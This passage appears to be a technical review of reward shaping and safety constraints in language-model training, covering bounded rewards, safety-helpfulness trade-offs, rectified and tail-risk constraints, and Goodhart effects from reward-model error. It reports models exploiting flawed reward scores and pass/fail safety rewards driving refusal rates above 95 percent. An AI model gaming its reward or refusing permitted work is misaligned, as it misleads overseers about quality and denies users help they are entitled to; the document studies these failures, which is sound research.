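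The results of the fixed ceilings support this explanation, because they helped with the same model and training algorithm. Min-max scaling is consistent with it too, even though its limits move and it worked well, because it converts every score to a number between 0 and 1. One point is worth 0.2 when the scores span 5 points and 0.05 when they span 20, whereas with clipping a point inside the range is always worth a full point. The rewards that stayed between two fixed numbers performed best, the log-sigmoid reward with only an upper limit came next, and the three with no fixed limit collapsed.

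The shapes also differ in scale, which complicates the comparison. The default KL strength was 0.005, and the same penalty has more effect relative to a reward between 0 and 1 than to a raw score that varies by several points. Some of PAR's advantage may therefore come from a relatively stronger KL penalty. But standardizing also puts rewards on a small scale, and it failed, so scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A direct test would clip the score to a range fixed at the start of training. If that worked, the moving range would be the likely cause.

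### Stability or less gaming

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a partly written response will earn. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, which makes the policy's updates erratic. Fu and colleagues consider this an important reason why bounded rewards help. They prove that the variance of the total reward the critic predicts is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the factor by which a reward's value shrinks with each step of delay. With their γ of 0.999 this limit is a million, which is too loose to explain much about their experiments. Apart from the KL penalty, the variance is in fact at most 1/4, because the shaped reward arrives once, at the end, and lies between 0 and 1.

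PAR helped less with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and instead compares several responses to the same prompt. With Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell during training from about 0.68 to 0.52 under the unshaped reward, and it still fell to about 0.62 with PAR. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the unshaped reward finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 compared with 0.81. Part of PAR's success with PPO therefore probably came from more stable training rather than from a weaker incentive to exploit the score.

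GRPO can also undo the sigmoid's flattening, because it subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose five responses score 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6 points above the reference. Their PAR rewards differ by less than 0.02, but after the division the best and worst are 2.8 units apart, almost as far as with unshaped scores. A hard cap at 3 would give all five the same reward, leaving GRPO no difference to magnify.

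### The best bounded reward is pass/fail

A pass/fail reward is the simplest shape, and in one idealized setting it is also the best. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The developer first picks a reward between 0 and B for every response. The language model then adopts the best policy for that reward under a KL penalty. The developer wants the resulting policy to maximize the user's value, U.

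Using U itself as the reward is usually a mistake, because the KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior. In the paper's example, a model initially answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the rewards equal these values and β is 1, the probability of the neutral response rises to only 23 percent, and the average value is 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3, the probability rises to 69 percent, and the average value is 1.69.

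The general result follows from how the average value changes when the developer raises the reward of a single response y:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[U]}{\partial\, r(y)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\pi(y)\,\big(U(y) - \mathbb{E}[U]\big)$$

Raising the reward makes that response more common, which helps only if the response is better than the current average. Every response above the average should therefore get the full reward B, and every response below it should get 0. The level for a prompt x is then

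$$m^*(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)}\big[U(x,y)\big]$$

where π* is the policy that results from this reward. In other words, the pass mark equals the average value that the model delivers once it has adapted to the pass mark. In the example it is 1.69, which the neutral response passes and the left-leaning one fails.

The level has to differ between prompts. If the two responses to another question scored 5 and 6, the level would be 5.69. Using a level of 1.69 for every prompt would pass both responses and leave the model unchanged. Wang and colleagues estimate the level by sampling responses from the starting model and searching for the value that satisfies the equation.

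In practice they replace the abrupt step with a sigmoid centered on m*, because a tiny difference in score near the step can change the reward from 0 to B. They used the sigmoid to steer Qwen3-8B as it generated text, without retraining, and compared it with a plain cap on the score. The unsteered model's average score was 2.95. With a steering method called controlled decoding, the average was 3.10 with no shaping, 2.96 with the cap and 3.37 with the sigmoid, so the cap removed nearly all of the gain from steering. With another method, ARGS, the average was 3.26 with no shaping, 3.29 with the cap and 3.40 with the sigmoid.

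Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results of capping to lost distinctions, since a cap rewards an acceptable response and an excellent one equally if both are above it. Capping does lose those distinctions, but that may not explain these figures. Wang and colleagues kept shared settings the same across methods, and the best bound for the sigmoid with controlled decoding was 10. If the cap was also at 10, it was far above the average score and may have affected few responses. A pass/fail reward also erases every distinction above its threshold, but it has the advantage of a threshold near the typical response, where distinguishing better from worse is most useful.

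The theorem assumes that U is the user's true value, which a developer doesn't know. The experiments used a learned reward model instead. If that model is flawed, the theorem describes the most effective way to raise a flawed score within the permitted range. A pass/fail reward at this level therefore serves to maximize the score. It limits gaming only through B, which caps the KL divergence from the starting model at B/β. A developer wanting less pressure on the score would choose a smaller B or a lower pass mark.

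In a further experiment, raising the reward model's score did not improve the responses as judged by GPT-4. The researchers steered the model more strongly with ARGS and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those of the unsteered model. Without a cap, the score rose, but the steered model won or tied fewer than 40 percent of the comparisons. Caps of 2 and 5 lowered the score but raised that percentage.

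The shaped reward won or tied about 67 percent of comparisons with unshaped steering, which overstates its lead because ties count in its favor. It also kept its advantage when the researchers added random noise to the score, but Gao and colleagues found that random noise is less dangerous than systematic errors in scoring unfamiliar responses. A second reward model is a harder test, and the gains were smaller for the pair of models that disagreed more.

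### When a policy rarely passes

A pass/fail reward gives little guidance to a model that scores far below the threshold. Fu and colleagues tested a close approximation of one, a steep sigmoid centered three points above the reference. The model improved slowly at first because its responses received almost no reward, and it later exploited the score anyway. A three-point lead corresponds to a predicted preference of 0.95, so a threshold there encourages the model to go well into the region where the score had stopped being reliable.

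The same problem arises when passing requires several things at once. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) concerns medical chatbots that train on checklists, where a judge marks each item and the reward is usually a weighted sum. Under a sum, a model can miss the one decision that matters and recover the points with easy advice. The alternative is to group the items and reward a group only if the response satisfies all of them. If the items are independent, the benefit of improving item i is

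$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]}{\partial p_i} = w \prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

where w is the group's share of the total weight and pⱼ is the probability of satisfying item j. In a group of four, if the other three items each have a 90 percent chance, improving the last one earns 73 percent of w. If they each have a 30 percent chance, it earns less than 3 percent. This protects against collecting easy points, but it also gives a weak model little reason to improve.

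In the experiment, training Qwen3-4B on the weighted sum raised its checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which assess whether the response makes the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Putting the same items, unchanged, into pass/fail groups recovered a third of that loss. The full method also rewrote each group as a single description and added a condition that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 35.0 on the checklist and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. The latter score is still far below the untrained model's, so the groups reduced the gaming but did not eliminate it.

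### Switching between safety and helpfulness

A more basic problem with a pass/fail safety reward is that refusals pass. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a test on Qwen3-4B in which a response earned 1 if a safety classifier judged both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. Even with the reward capped at 1, the refusal rate rose from 12.9 to 96.6 percent when the model answered without visible reasoning, and from 6.5 to 95.2 percent when it reasoned first. A careful answer earned no more than a refusal, and refusing was the surest way to pass. Limiting the credit for safety prevents over-refusal only if something else rewards useful answers.

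An early solution was to switch between two rewards. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on a family of chat models from Meta, used separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, each with scores between 0 and 1:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is flagged or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The flag marked prompts that might lead to unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, the cutoff of 0.15 caught 55 percent of the unsafe responses (a recall of 0.55), and 89 percent of the responses it caught were unsafe (a precision of 0.89). An unsafe response that the cutoff missed would be rewarded for its helpfulness alone if its prompt had no flag.

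The rule applies a threshold only to prompts without a flag. On flagged prompts, the reward was the safety score however high it was, so training still maximized safety on the prompts where over-refusal is most likely. Switching from the safety score to the helpfulness score can also rank responses in the wrong order. On a prompt without a flag, an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a perfectly safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets only 0.05.

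A second reward in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* mostly avoids this reversal. An ordinary safe answer earns its helpfulness score H, a refusal earns min(−5, H), and an unsafe response earns min(−10, H). As long as helpfulness scores stay above −5, every ordinary safe answer scores higher than every refusal, and every refusal scores higher than every unsafe response. When the model responded without visible reasoning, training with this reward lowered its refusal rate to 5.3 percent, below the original model's rate. One safety judge rated 98.1 percent of the responses safe, up from 64.7 percent before training. A second judge rated only 86.5 percent safe, down from 99.7 percent under the pass/fail reward. The model was much more useful than under the pass/fail reward but somewhat less safe, and how much less depends on the judge.

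*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses fixed rewards. A safe response to a harmful prompt earns 1.5 points. For prompts that are only sensitive, a safe response earns 0.5 points and answering instead of refusing earns another 1, so most of the credit depends on being useful.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

OpenAI used a smoother reward for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) score every response to a safety-related prompt for helpfulness h and safety s, both between 0 and 1, and use the product h · s as the reward. A response that fully complies with the content policy has a safety score of 1, so further caution cannot raise it. A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as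 explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

The following hypothetical scores show the incentives:

| Response to a risky question | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Answer with some borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| High-level answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The high-level answer gets six times the reward of the bare refusal, which strongly encourages the model to find something useful it can safely say. But the borderline answer gets the most reward, because the product lets extra helpfulness compensate for a small violation. Even the full instructions get more than a bare refusal. The product therefore limits the credit for safety without setting a strict minimum. To set one, a developer would have to give a safety score of 0 to every answer below it.

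Yuan and colleagues compared this training with an older method that rewarded correct refusals, using two otherwise similar models and about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new method was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe responses to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90 percent of its responses safe, compared with 87 percent of the other model's. They found its response more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent, and they considered a third fewer of its responses clearly unsafe.

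The comparison supports the training method as a whole but doesn't show how much the product contributed, because the new method also used different example responses before reinforcement learning. Those examples taught the model to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. To measure the effect of the reward's shape, a developer would have to use the same examples for every reward and compare the product with a weighted sum or a strict pass mark on safety.

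## Average safety and the safety of each response

A policy can meet a threshold on mean cost and still give many unsafe responses, such as the 25 percent in the earlier example with three responses. If safe responses cost −m and unsafe ones cost +c, a threshold of 0 permits an unsafe share of up to m/(m + c), which rises as the safe responses become safer. In the example, offsetting the unsafe answers (+3) with refusals (−4) instead of careful answers (−1) would raise that share to 57 percent.

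Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They describe a model whose answers to two prompts get harm scores of −10 and +5. If the prompts are equally common, the mean is −2.5, which is below the threshold of 0, so the constraint treats the model as safe. The second score could rise to +10 before the constraint had any effect. One model they trained with an average constraint answered questions about crime safely, but failed to warn that posting prank police videos on YouTube can be harmful and even illegal. During training, the number of unsafe responses rose after the mean harm score had met the threshold.

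When safety and helpfulness conflict, an average constraint encourages a policy to use extra safety on easy prompts to offset less safety on others. Chittepu and colleagues show that, with their method of choosing the multiplier, the best policy's mean cost equals the limit whenever the multiplier is above zero, so it is no safer on average than the limit requires.

### Removing the credit for very safe responses

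Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the remedy that Peng and colleagues propose, replaces the cost C with max(C, 0). A response at −10 then counts as 0, so it can't offset a response at +5. Because max(C, 0) is never negative, its mean is 0 only if every response meets the threshold. The per-response constraint becomes the min-max problem

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; -\mathbb{E}[R] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C, 0)\big]$$

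If a policy gives any unsafe responses, the inner maximization can raise λ without limit, so only policies with no unsafe responses have a finite value.

In practice, when a response has a cost of at most 0, the algorithm only tries to increase helpfulness. For the other responses in the batch, it uses the same weighted objective as Safe RLHF, (R − λC)/(1 + λ). Each round, it then raises λ in proportion to the batch average of max(C, 0), up to a fixed maximum.

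Unlike the multiplier in Safe RLHF, this λ never falls, because no policy can have a mean of max(C, 0) below 0. For the same reason, Slater's condition fails and the usual theory of multipliers doesn't apply. Under a KL penalty, every response keeps some probability at any finite λ, so the share of unsafe responses approaches zero as λ grows but never reaches it.

Rectification also puts a hard cap on the safety score at the threshold, so a response gets no extra reward for exceeding it. Suppose the starting model gives each of the three responses a third of the time and β is 0.5. An ordinary multiplier of 2/3 reduces unsafe answers to 1.8 percent, but 49 percent of responses are refusals, because a refusal's higher safety score makes up for its lack of helpfulness. A rectified penalty with λ = 1 also reduces unsafe answers to 1.8 percent, but 96 percent of responses are careful answers and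 only 2 percent are refusals.

Peng and colleagues tested RePO on Alpaca-7B and a fine-tuned Llama3.2-3B. They compared it with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which applies DPO to safety and helpfulness one after the other.

| Model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Mean cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
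| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Safe RLHF rows clearly show that a model can have a low average cost and still give many unsafe responses. The Llama model's mean cost was −6.92, yet 23 percent of its responses scored above 0. The percentages from GPT-4's evaluation are lower, but they come from a largely different set of prompts.

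On Llama, RePO also had a much lower mean cost than Safe RLHF, so a stricter average threshold might have achieved some of the same improvement. The Alpaca results are better evidence for rectification itself, because the mean costs were similar but the share of unsafe responses fell from 9.4 to 3.9 percent. However, the Safe RLHF team had released its own Alpaca-based model, and if the comparison used that model, its training may have differed in other ways.

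RePO's mean costs were still far below the threshold. Its objective neither rewards nor prevents costs that low. When training makes unsafe answers less probable, the answers that replace them may happen to be very cautious.

### Limiting the frequency or severity of violations

A developer who doesn't need every response to be safe can limit how often responses exceed the threshold b:

$$P(C > b) \le \varepsilon$$

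This is a value-at-risk (VaR) constraint, a term from finance. It treats a cost just above b the same as an extremely high one. To take severity into account, a developer can limit the mean of the worst cases, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR):

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon = \min_\eta \left( \eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - \eta, 0)\big] \right) \le b$$

With ε = 0.1, CVaR is the mean cost of the worst 10 percent of responses. Any policy that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the VaR constraint with the same ε and b, because if every response in the worst 10 percent had a cost above b, their mean would be above b too.

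For the three-response example, with a threshold of 0 and no KL penalty, the constraints give these results:

| Constraint | Unsafe share under the best policy | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost at most 0 | 25% | 2.25 |
| Mean of the worst 10% at most 0 | 2.5% | 2.025 |
| At most 1% of responses above 0 | 1% | 2.01 |
| No response above 0 | 0% | 2 |

If the unsafe answer had a cost of 30 instead of 3, the VaR constraint would still allow it 1 percent of the time, but the CVaR constraint would allow it only 0.3 percent. CVaR still lets low-cost responses offset high-cost ones, but only within the worst 10 percent.

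HC-RLHF's statistical test, by contrast, concerns only the mean and doesn't limit how many responses are above the threshold.

### Comparing whole distributions

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs relative to the starting model's. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), uses quantiles. The quantile Q(q) is the cost that a share q of the responses do not exceed. The trained model's costs are stochastically smaller than the starting model's if

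$$Q_\pi(q) \le Q_{\pi_0}(q) \quad \text{for every } q$$

For any given cost, the trained model then exceeds it no more often than the starting model does.

This condition can be both too strict and too lenient. Suppose the starting model gives each of the three responses a third of the time. A policy that always gives the careful answer fails, because its safest third is less safe than the starting model's refusals. But a policy can pass while being unsafe a third of the time, because the starting model was unsafe just as often.

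RAD uses a softer requirement that adds up the improvements:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\, \max\big(Q_{\pi_0}(q) - Q_\pi(q),\, 0\big)\, dq \ge \kappa$$

The weights w(q) determine how much each quantile of the distribution counts. Uniform weights count all quantiles equally, CVaR weights count only the upper tail, and VaR weights count a single quantile. Several other weightings rise gradually toward the worst cases.

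To train with this requirement, the algorithm samples responses, estimates a fixed set of cost quantiles, and gives a response credit for each quantile that its cost does not exceed. With CVaR weights, a response gets credit only for the upper quantiles, so all responses with costs below those quantiles get the same credit, however safe they are.

Because the formula leaves out quantiles that get worse, it doesn't guarantee dominance, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose 90 percent of the starting model's responses have a cost of 0 and the rest have a cost of 5. After training, 90 percent have a cost of −12 and the rest have a cost of 8. With uniform weights, the improvements add up to 10.8, so the model passes at κ = 10 even though its worst responses are more harmful than before.

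With uniform weights, the requirement is looser than a constraint on mean cost. Chittepu and colleagues show that the reduction in mean cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations. The improvements are therefore at least as large as the reduction, so any policy that lowers the mean cost by κ meets the requirement. Chittepu and colleagues expect the deteriorations to shrink toward zero during training, but the requirement doesn't guarantee this.

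The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, with κ = 10 for RAD and a corresponding mean-cost threshold of −10 for Safe RLHF. The researchers trained each version with three random seeds. They measured the share of safe responses with the same cost model used in training. They also had GPT-4o-mini compare how the versions responded to HarmBench, a set of adversarial harmful prompts not used in training.

| Method | Safe responses | HarmBench: wins / ties / losses against Safe RLHF |
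|---|---|---|
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 29 / 47 / 25 |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28 / 52 / 20 |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30 / 49 / 21 |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | 25 / 50 / 26 |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | 34 / 37 / 29 |
| RAD, uniform weights | 92% | 38 / 22 / 40 |
| RAD, VaR weights | 88% | 40 / 29 / 32 |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |

Before this training, 55 percent of the model's responses were safe. The paper concludes that RAD gives a higher proportion of safe responses than Safe RLHF, but the RAD versions with uniform and VaR weights were slightly below Safe RLHF on average and varied considerably between seeds. The benefit seems to come from emphasizing the tail rather than from comparing whole distributions. Even the better versions had only a small advantage on HarmBench, where win rates typically varied by several percentage points between seeds.

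The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but gave fewer unsafe responses, so ranking the two models by average cost would have misleadingly made Safe RLHF look safer. The CVaR version was also less helpful than Safe RLHF according to the reward model. The versions with exponential, power and Wang weights were about as helpful as Safe RLHF and had a higher share of safe responses.

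### A multiplier for each training example

An average constraint uses one multiplier for every prompt, although some prompts need much more pressure than others. In July 2026, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, gave each training example its own constraint and multiplier. If ℓᵢ measures how badly the model does on example i, the constraint is

$$\ell_i(\pi) \le b + u_i, \quad \text{at a price of } \beta' u_i^2$$

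The allowance uᵢ lets the model miss the threshold on examples where meeting it is impossible or too hard. A high β′ makes the constraint nearly strict, while a low one permits larger exceptions. Each multiplier rises while its example violates the constraint, but the penalty on exceptions pulls it down, so a mislabeled or impossible example can't raise its multiplier forever.

The safety constraints applied to the probability of refusing instead of a cost score. The model had to give a standard refusal with at least a certain probability on every unsafe prompt and at most a certain probability on every harmless one. Within these limits, it had to stay close to a helpful but unsafe model.

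The unsafe prompts came from BeaverTails, a public dataset, and covered violence, financial crime and privacy violations. The researchers kept only examples on which all annotators agreed. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with individual constraints on each example, an average constraint or a fixed penalty. On the worst 5 percent of test examples, the safety constraint function averaged 0.09 with individual constraints, 0.31 with an average constraint and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. The model with individual constraints also stayed closer to the helpful model.

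It refused all the unsafe test prompts, while its win rate for following ordinary instructions fell by 5 percent. For the average constraint and the other methods, reaching the same refusal rate lowered the win rate by 9 percent. On prompts from a different safety dataset, 96 percent of its responses were harmless according to a cost model, compared with 53 and 78 percent for average constraints at two levels.

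Hounie and colleagues found that making the average threshold stricter did not remove the largest violations in another task, ranking search results. A higher fixed penalty reduced moderate violations but left the largest ones almost unchanged. Both changes mostly improved examples that were already easy.

The safety results mainly concern refusals, which the researchers detected by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". The experiment doesn't show whether individual constraints help a model give careful, useful answers to risky questions. The constraints cover only the training examples. When the researchers used a smaller safety dataset, meeting the constraints in training did not generalize to new prompts, so they used BeaverTails instead.

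### Ruling out unsafe responses

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start from the strict constraint that every response must be safe. They leave the reward of safe responses unchanged and set the reward of unsafe ones to minus infinity. Under a KL penalty, the best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } C(x,y) \le 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

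In the three-response example with β = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, this policy gives 98 percent careful answers, 2 percent refusals and no unsafe answers. As with RePO, there is no added benefit to making a safe response even safer.

No cost model or multiplier is necessary to train toward this policy. The method starts from pairs of responses in which annotators have marked the more helpful one and labeled each as safe or unsafe. It then changes the pairs as follows:

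1. If the more helpful response is safe, keep the pair.
2. If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them, so that training prefers the safe one.
3. If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

The method then applies ordinary DPO to the resulting pairs. An optional margin requires a larger gap between safe and unsafe responses. In theory the margin leaves the best policy unchanged, but in practice a very large one made the model less helpful.

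The swap is essential, because when Kim and colleagues merely removed pairs whose preferred response was unsafe, the model gave harmless responses to only 26.5 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution. Discarding a pair in which both responses are unsafe also means that the model learns nothing from it, although such prompts may be the ones on which it most needs correction.

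On the main test set, a cost model rated about 97 percent of SafeDPO's responses harmless, and GPT-4 rated all of them harmless. Human annotators scored SafeDPO about the same as Safe RLHF, with 0.943 versus 0.932 for safety and 0.499 versus 0.497 for helpfulness, though this comparison covered only 200 responses per method. SafeDPO's clearest advantage over Safe RLHF is its much simpler training.

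The difference is larger on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones. Some of the harmless prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. SafeDPO gave no harmful answers but refused or partly refused 12.4 percent of the harmless prompts. Safe RLHF gave harmful answers to 15.5 percent of the unsafe prompts and refused 3.2 percent of the harmless ones. SafeDPO therefore gave 31 fewer harmful answers and 23 more needless refusals.

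### The price of stricter constraints

Over-refusal is the most visible drawback of a strict constraint. Kim and colleagues suggest that SafeDPO becomes conservative when a harmless prompt resembles an unsafe one. An average constraint can allow an occasional unsafe answer to such a prompt in exchange for many useful ones, but a strict constraint doesn't let helpfulness offset the risk of an unsafe answer.

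A strict constraint may also be impossible to meet. SafeDPO's theory assumes that the starting model has at least some minimum probability of giving a safe response to every prompt. This is reasonable if a refusal always counts as safe, but a flawed cost model may score even a refusal above the threshold. RePO would then keep raising its penalty until it reached the maximum, making the model less helpful. The adjustable allowances of Hounie and colleagues are one way to avoid this, but they give up the guarantee for some examples.

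Rare violations are hard to measure during training. Suppose one response in a thousand is unsafe and each batch has 64 responses. About 94 percent of batches contain no unsafe response, so they provide no information about how to avoid one. A batch with a single unsafe response gives an estimated rate of 1.6 percent, 16 times the true rate. CVaR is also hard to estimate, because the worst 1 percent of a batch this size is less than one response. The mean cost is much easier to estimate because every response contributes to it.

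Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, analyze this instability for reinforcement learning in general. Their solution is to limit the probability of violation indirectly, through the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost:

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\right)\sigma^2 \le (b - \mu)^2, \qquad \mu \le b$$

The mean and standard deviation both use the whole batch, so the estimate stays stable when violations are rare. The constraint is very cautious because it guarantees a violation probability of at most ε for any distribution with that mean and standard deviation. With a threshold of 0, a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 5, it guarantees only that at most 20 percent of the costs are above the threshold. If the costs were normally distributed, 2.3 percent would be above it. To guarantee 1 percent with the same standard deviation, the mean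 would have to be about −50. For a chatbot, this would bring back the pressure for extremely high safety scores. In the three simulated environments that Tangri and Calliess tested, their method was the only one that reliably met the VaR constraint, but none of the tests involved language models.

Individual errors of the cost model also matter more under strict constraints. If the cost model wrongly assigns a high cost to one harmless response, that response barely changes the mean used by an average constraint, but a strict constraint requires the model to avoid it. For example, a per-response threshold of 0 would forbid the harmless advice to call a locksmith, which the Safe RLHF cost model scored as unsafe.

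Errors in the cost model can also recreate the pressure that rectification was supposed to remove. Suppose a model's harmless answers have a true cost of −1, but the cost model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1. About 16 percent of these answers will score above 0. If the model can't predict the errors, it can reduce these violations only by lowering the true cost of its answers. Reducing them to 0.1 percent would require a true cost of about −3.1, which may mean replacing careful answers with refusals.

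If the error goes the other way, a strict constraint offers no extra protection. A harmful response with a score of −2 counts as completely safe, and only its helpfulness and the KL penalty determine how often the model gives it.

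## What a threshold does to errors in the safety score

Even a strict threshold on every response lets through a harmful response that the cost model scores as safe. How often this happens depends on how the score errs, and on what training maximizes once the model meets the threshold. A simple model treats the safety score as a sum,

$$S = V + X$$

where V is the true safety of a response and X is the error. Both vary across the responses of the starting model, and the developer sees only S.

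### Why the shape of the error matters

Suppose true safety V and error X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Because they vary equally, each contributes half of any score on average. Responses with a score of s therefore have an average true safety of s/2, which is 1 for a score of 2 and 5 for a score of 10. Under these assumptions, stopping at a threshold only gives up safety, because average true safety always rises with the score.

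The result changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is an example. With this error and the same normally distributed true safety, the averages are:

| Score | True safety, normal error | True safety, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
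| 4 | 2.00 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.20 |

Average true safety peaks at a score of about 3.3 and then declines toward 0, the average for all responses. At a score of 10, the error accounts for 9.6 of the 10 points. A true safety above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million responses, while an error above 10 occurs about once in a thousand, so a very high score almost always results from a large error. The decline is caused by the error's heavy tail rather than its larger variance. If the error were normal with the same variance, average true safety would be a quarter of the score and would keep rising with it.

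*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved the general result. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The paper considers responses that score at least t, as t increases. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true quality of these responses returns to the average for all responses, so optimization achieves nothing. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and true quality has no upper limit, their average true quality grows without limit.

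When the error is heavy-tailed, a moderate threshold avoids the scores that consist almost entirely of error. This is the clearest theoretical argument for targeting a threshold instead of maximizing the score. The right threshold depends on the error's distribution, which a developer can't determine from the scores alone.

It is uncertain whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The scores were approximately normally distributed, which suggests a light-tailed error. An automated search for inputs with extreme scores found none above 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. A policy that used the best of these inputs 1 percent of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. But the search covered only a tiny part of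 the possible inputs, and Starling scores general quality, not safety.

Light tails alone also don't make it safe to maximize the score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score fell even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and true quality are not independent. The features that make a proxy overrate a response may also make the response worse.

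Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which errors that depend on true quality remove the benefit of a high score, even without heavy tails. The proxy scores responses exactly unless their true quality is between −1 and 1, in which case it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from responses in that middle range with large positive errors. As the required score rises, average true quality levels off at 1, although they give the limit as 0. If the errors were independent of true quality, the average would keep growing without limit.

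### Rare errors can satisfy an average

A limit on KL divergence does not prevent the problem if the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose a policy behaves like the starting model except that one response in 100 has an error above 1,000. Its average score rises by at least 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.15, even though the starting model gives such a response about once in a billion under the t-distribution, because the other 99 percent of responses are the same as before.

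When errors are more extreme, the same gain takes a smaller KL divergence. If one response in 100,000 has an error above a million, the average again rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. With a standard normal error, raising the average error by 10 would take a KL divergence of at least 50.

A threshold on the average score has the same weakness, since a few enormous errors can raise the average above any level. This most affects methods that minimize KL divergence subject to a floor or target on the average, as Moskovitz and colleagues did in their dialogue experiment. When errors are heavy-tailed, the policy that reaches the required average with the least change keeps nearly all responses the same and adds a few with extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues reach the same conclusion for an objective that combines a bounded function of the average score with a KL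 penalty. Near-optimal policies for that objective get almost all the available reward, while their true quality stays close to that of the starting model.

Capping each response's score before averaging removes this possibility. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart but warn that it can discard real information. For example, a stock-trading system whose rewards are clipped to a fixed range has no incentive to prefer a moderate loss to a huge one. This is a reason to cap a safety score only at the top, so that a disastrous response still scores lower than a mildly harmful one.

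### Maximizing helpfulness at a fixed safety score

Even with well-behaved errors, a system that meets a threshold usually goes on to maximize something else. Let h be the helpfulness of a response, also standard normal, with a correlation of −ρ with true safety and no correlation with the error. If the three quantities are jointly normal, the average true safety of responses with score s and helpfulness h is

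$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s,\, h] = \frac{(1-\rho^2)\,s - \rho\,h}{2 - \rho^2}$$

With ρ = 0.5 and the score held at 2, this gives the following values. The last column is the smallest KL divergence a policy with these averages can have.

| Helpfulness | Average true safety | Average error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
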